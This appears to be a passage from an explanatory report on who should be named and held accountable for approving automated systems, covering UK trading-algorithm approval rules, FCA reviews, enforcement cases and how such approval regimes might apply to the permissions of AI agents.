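Britain regulates the approval itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. Beforehand, the firm must set limits on how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of markets it uses. These limits amount to a permitted-action list required by law. The firm must also record when each material change to the software was made, what changed, who made it and who approved it, though it does not have to record why.

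Approving an algorithm is also a "certification function" under the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial conduct regulator. The firm must assess whether the approver is fit and proper for the role, issue a certificate and repeat both steps every year. *SYSC 27.8 Definitions of the FCA certification functions*, in the FCA Handbook, covers approval of a whole algorithm, part of one, an amendment or a combination of several, including algorithms the firm has bought from someone else. Moving an existing algorithm to a market where the firm has not traded before counts as a new deployment.

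Several people often sign the list. If they approve different aspects of the decision, all of them count as approvers. If people of different ranks approve the same aspect, only the most senior counts, provided the firm's procedures require that person to review the junior's decision in detail. Otherwise, both count.

If the hospital adopted these rules, the pharmacist who approved the dose and the engineer who approved the software would both count as approvers. If the chief pharmacist then had to review the pharmacist's reasoning in detail, only the chief pharmacist would count as the approver of the dose. If the procedure required only a quick signature, both pharmacists would count. A senior person who signs without looking would therefore still be accountable, as would a junior whose superior was never expected to check.

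One weakness of the definition is that it excludes junior employees whose work is reviewed in detail, even if they made the original mistake. This is less serious than it seems, because the definition only determines who needs a certificate. The FCA can still act against any employee covered by its conduct rules who fails to use due skill, care and diligence. A more serious weakness is that two people can each approve their own aspect without considering how the aspects interact, which is how the compounding dose got through. Whoever authorises the whole deployment would have to look for problems caused by these interactions.

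### What the regulator found at ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Most kept complete inventories of their algorithms and had documented who was accountable for developing, testing and deploying them. In some cases, though, the inventory did not name the people approved to operate an algorithm. In others, it was unclear who was responsible for important steps in deployment, or for the controls that check orders before and after a trade. Those controls include the type of limit that Knight had failed to connect.

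Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the seller's simulated tests, and some had a poor technical understanding of how the seller developed the product. An approver at such a firm is in the same position as a hospital manager who approves a supplier's agent after reading its brochure.

The better firms had practices that a hospital could copy. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however minor, and some checked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Firms also tested new algorithms on small pilot trades before using them fully.

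The FCA did not publish how many firms had each problem, and ten firms are too few to represent the industry. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it asked only two of the ten for attestations, which are formal statements from a firm's leaders that the firm has made or will make a change. By that September, the FCA had made no further requests for data.

### Britain's plan to drop the certificate

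Approvers in Britain may soon not need a certificate, because the government decided in April 2026 to remove the certification regime from legislation. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that a large majority of consultation respondents favoured this. Firms complained of thousands of yearly assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality that added little to what firms already recorded. A small minority argued that it supports a culture of personal accountability below the top managers. Many of the 58 responses came from firms that would save money, so the majority is better evidence of what the industry wants than of what works.

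In October, regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects its proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year. The FCA acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. It hopes to begin the change in the second half of 2027, but this depends on a bill that was still in committee in the House of Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

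Losing the certification requirement may matter little for trading algorithms. A separate regulation requires firms to designate someone to authorise deployment and to record who approved each change. An accurate record of who approved a change is more useful to an investigator than a certificate that the approver was a fit and proper person. Firms would still have to check that employees are suitable. Senior managers would also keep their "duty of responsibility", under which the regulator can penalise them if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

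### Punishing an approver

No regulator in either country appears to have published a case in which it punished someone for carelessly approving a trading algorithm. Regulators have usually fined the firm. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 and announced no penalty for the people who had designed the warning or set the limits.

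The nearest case involves the British bank TSB, which moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. Many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, was the senior manager responsible for TSB's outsourced work. The main supplier had assured TSB that it was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, found that Abarca had not made sure TSB properly checked those assurances, including whether the supplier's own subcontractors were ready. In 2023, it fined him £81,620. TSB itself had already been fined £48.65 million.

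A hospital manager who accepted a supplier's tests of single dose rises might face something similar. The case also shows that a regulator can punish an individual for weak checking without proving dishonesty. The regulator didn't have to show that Abarca wanted the migration to fail or knew that it would. But he was a senior manager with a defined area of responsibility, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen to a pharmacist or an engineer in a more junior role.

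### Nominated individuals and responsible officers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a narrower approach. Each car authorised to drive itself must have a company that answers for how it drives. The company must nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it gives the authorities. If the company withholds safety information or gives false or misleading safety information, both the company and the nominated individual can be prosecuted. The offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured. The government aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

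The Act also protects the person in the driver's seat, who is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Under such a law, a passenger in a self-driving car would be in a much better position than Rafaela Vasquez, though she was a test driver whose job was to watch the road. But the nominated individual is responsible for what the company discloses. An engineer who chose a dangerous manoeuvre, and whose company reported it accurately, has not committed this offence, though the company could still lose its authorisation. The Act therefore makes it harder to repeat Cruise's conduct after its crash than to repeat its engineers' earlier omission of the condition on pulling over.

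Under American food and drug law, an executive can be convicted for a violation they did not approve. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and they wrote to Park about Baltimore. He consulted his staff, who told him the manager there was dealing with the problem. When the inspectors returned in 1972, they still found signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250.

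In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. It did not have to show that he knew of the violation or took part in it. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. Penalties can be heavier than Park's. Two executives of an Iowa egg company each received three months in prison after its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, and an appeals court upheld their sentences in 2016.

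The doctrine also covers medical devices. If the supplier of the pain-relief agent sold a version with a higher dose limit than the FDA had authorised, prosecutors could charge the executive who had the power to stop the sale. That executive could be guilty without having seen the new limit. However, the doctrine requires a violation. If the FDA had authorised the list without a dose limit, selling it would normally be lawful and the doctrine would not apply, even if the supplier had chosen badly.

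### Scapegoats, refusals and empty signatures

A company that has to name someone may pick a person with little power, whom it can dismiss after a failure while leaving everyone else in place. The prosecutions of Vasquez and of Boeing's Mark Forkner show that people far below senior management can be blamed even when no rule requires a company to name someone. *Park* is better protection than a nomination because it makes liability depend on authority, whereas a company can nominate anyone. Finance has gone some way towards this by counting the people who actually approved the algorithm as responsible. A hospital could go further by letting only people with the power to refuse and to change the list sign it. Even then, an inquiry would have to question the people who gave the approver a deadline or withheld the test results.

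Professional licences would also make the burden uneven. A pharmacist or nurse who approves a dangerous list can lose the right to practise, but most software engineers have no licence. The hospital's pharmacist might then carry nearly all the personal risk for a decision that depended just as much on an engineer.

Personal accountability can also make approvers too cautious. Suppose a permission would spare 200 patients an hour of pain each year but carried a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would get the approver fired. The approver bears that risk but feels none of the pain, so refusing is safer for them even if most patients would want the permission. Holding people accountable for how carefully they decided, instead of for every bad result, reduces this problem, as the duty of responsibility does through its test of reasonable steps. Requiring reasons for refusals as well as approvals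 would also help. A hospital that recorded reasons only for approvals would push its staff towards refusing, the reverse of what the Pentagon's counter-drone memo does.

The hardest objection to answer is that people sign without understanding what they are signing. Knight's chief executive did, and many certificates in British banks seem to have become routine. The threat of punishment makes people want to protect themselves, and a busy manager may do that most quickly with a consultant's report that nobody reads. Accepting responsibility in advance doesn't solve this, since a person can sincerely accept responsibility for something they don't understand.

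The best reply is to require more of approvers before they sign. The hospital could require the pharmacist to write down the highest dose that the agent can reach in a night before approving its list. If the pharmacist had written "10% above the prescribed rate", a colleague could have seen the mistake and corrected it. This works only if the list is short. Nobody has compared accident rates at firms with and without named approvers, so the case for personal accountability still rests mostly on reasoning and a handful of examples. The case is reasonably good when one person can understand the list and is free to refuse approval, but weak when a named approver would mainly give the organisation someone to blame.

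### Permissions that change every day

A trading firm may change an algorithm every few weeks, but an organisation with many AI agents may add tools and change limits all the time. Suppose it has 200 agents and changes one permission on each every working day. A manager who spent eight hours a day on approvals would have 2.4 minutes for each change. The strictest firms in the FCA review, where a senior manager approves every change, could not keep that rule while running this many agents.

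A named person could instead approve outer limits and let other staff make changes within them without a new signature. At the hospital, the pharmacist and the engineer would jointly approve a ceiling on the total dose, a minimum interval between increases and the records the agent may use. A ward manager could then reduce the step from 10% to 5% in the morning and restore it in the afternoon. The software would reject a higher ceiling unless both the pharmacist and the engineer signed again. They would have to examine the worst combination of settings that their limits allowed, because a ward manager might eventually choose it. Approvals could also expire after, say, 90 days, so that nobody would be accountable for a forgotten permission.

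The definition of a significant change would need to be wider than FINRA's, which, in the SEC notice, generally covers code changes that affect how the strategy works, such as a different benchmark index, but not a change of data supplier. An agent's permissions can change through a settings file or a sentence of instructions, with no new code. New data can matter just as much, for example when a new records system changes what the time on a chart entry means. A new version of the underlying model should also count. The British rule on new markets is easier to apply, since moving the agent from a surgical ward to one for frail patients would be a new deployment.

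It isn't always obvious who approved a change. When a Claude Code user writes a rule that allows any Python program, the user has approved that rule, but an employer that lets users write such rules has made a choice too. The employer would also have to record who let an agent edit its own instructions, as carefully as it records a payment limit. Otherwise its log would list thousands of changes by the agent and none that a person approved.

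Outer limits on an agent's actions are least useful when it has a browser or a whole computer. Even then, the approver could sign to confirm that they had considered more limited tools and had a reason to reject them, and rejecting those tools is a decision for someone senior.

Finance also has a regulator that can inspect records and ban people from the industry. Most organisations that use agents have no comparable regulator, so the first tests of personal accountability may come from financial firms. Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect enforcement over failings in the use of AI the regulator has detected at more than 200 companies. Many of those companies will have senior managers who already answer for the areas where the failings occurred, whether or not anyone recorded who approved the AI's permissions.
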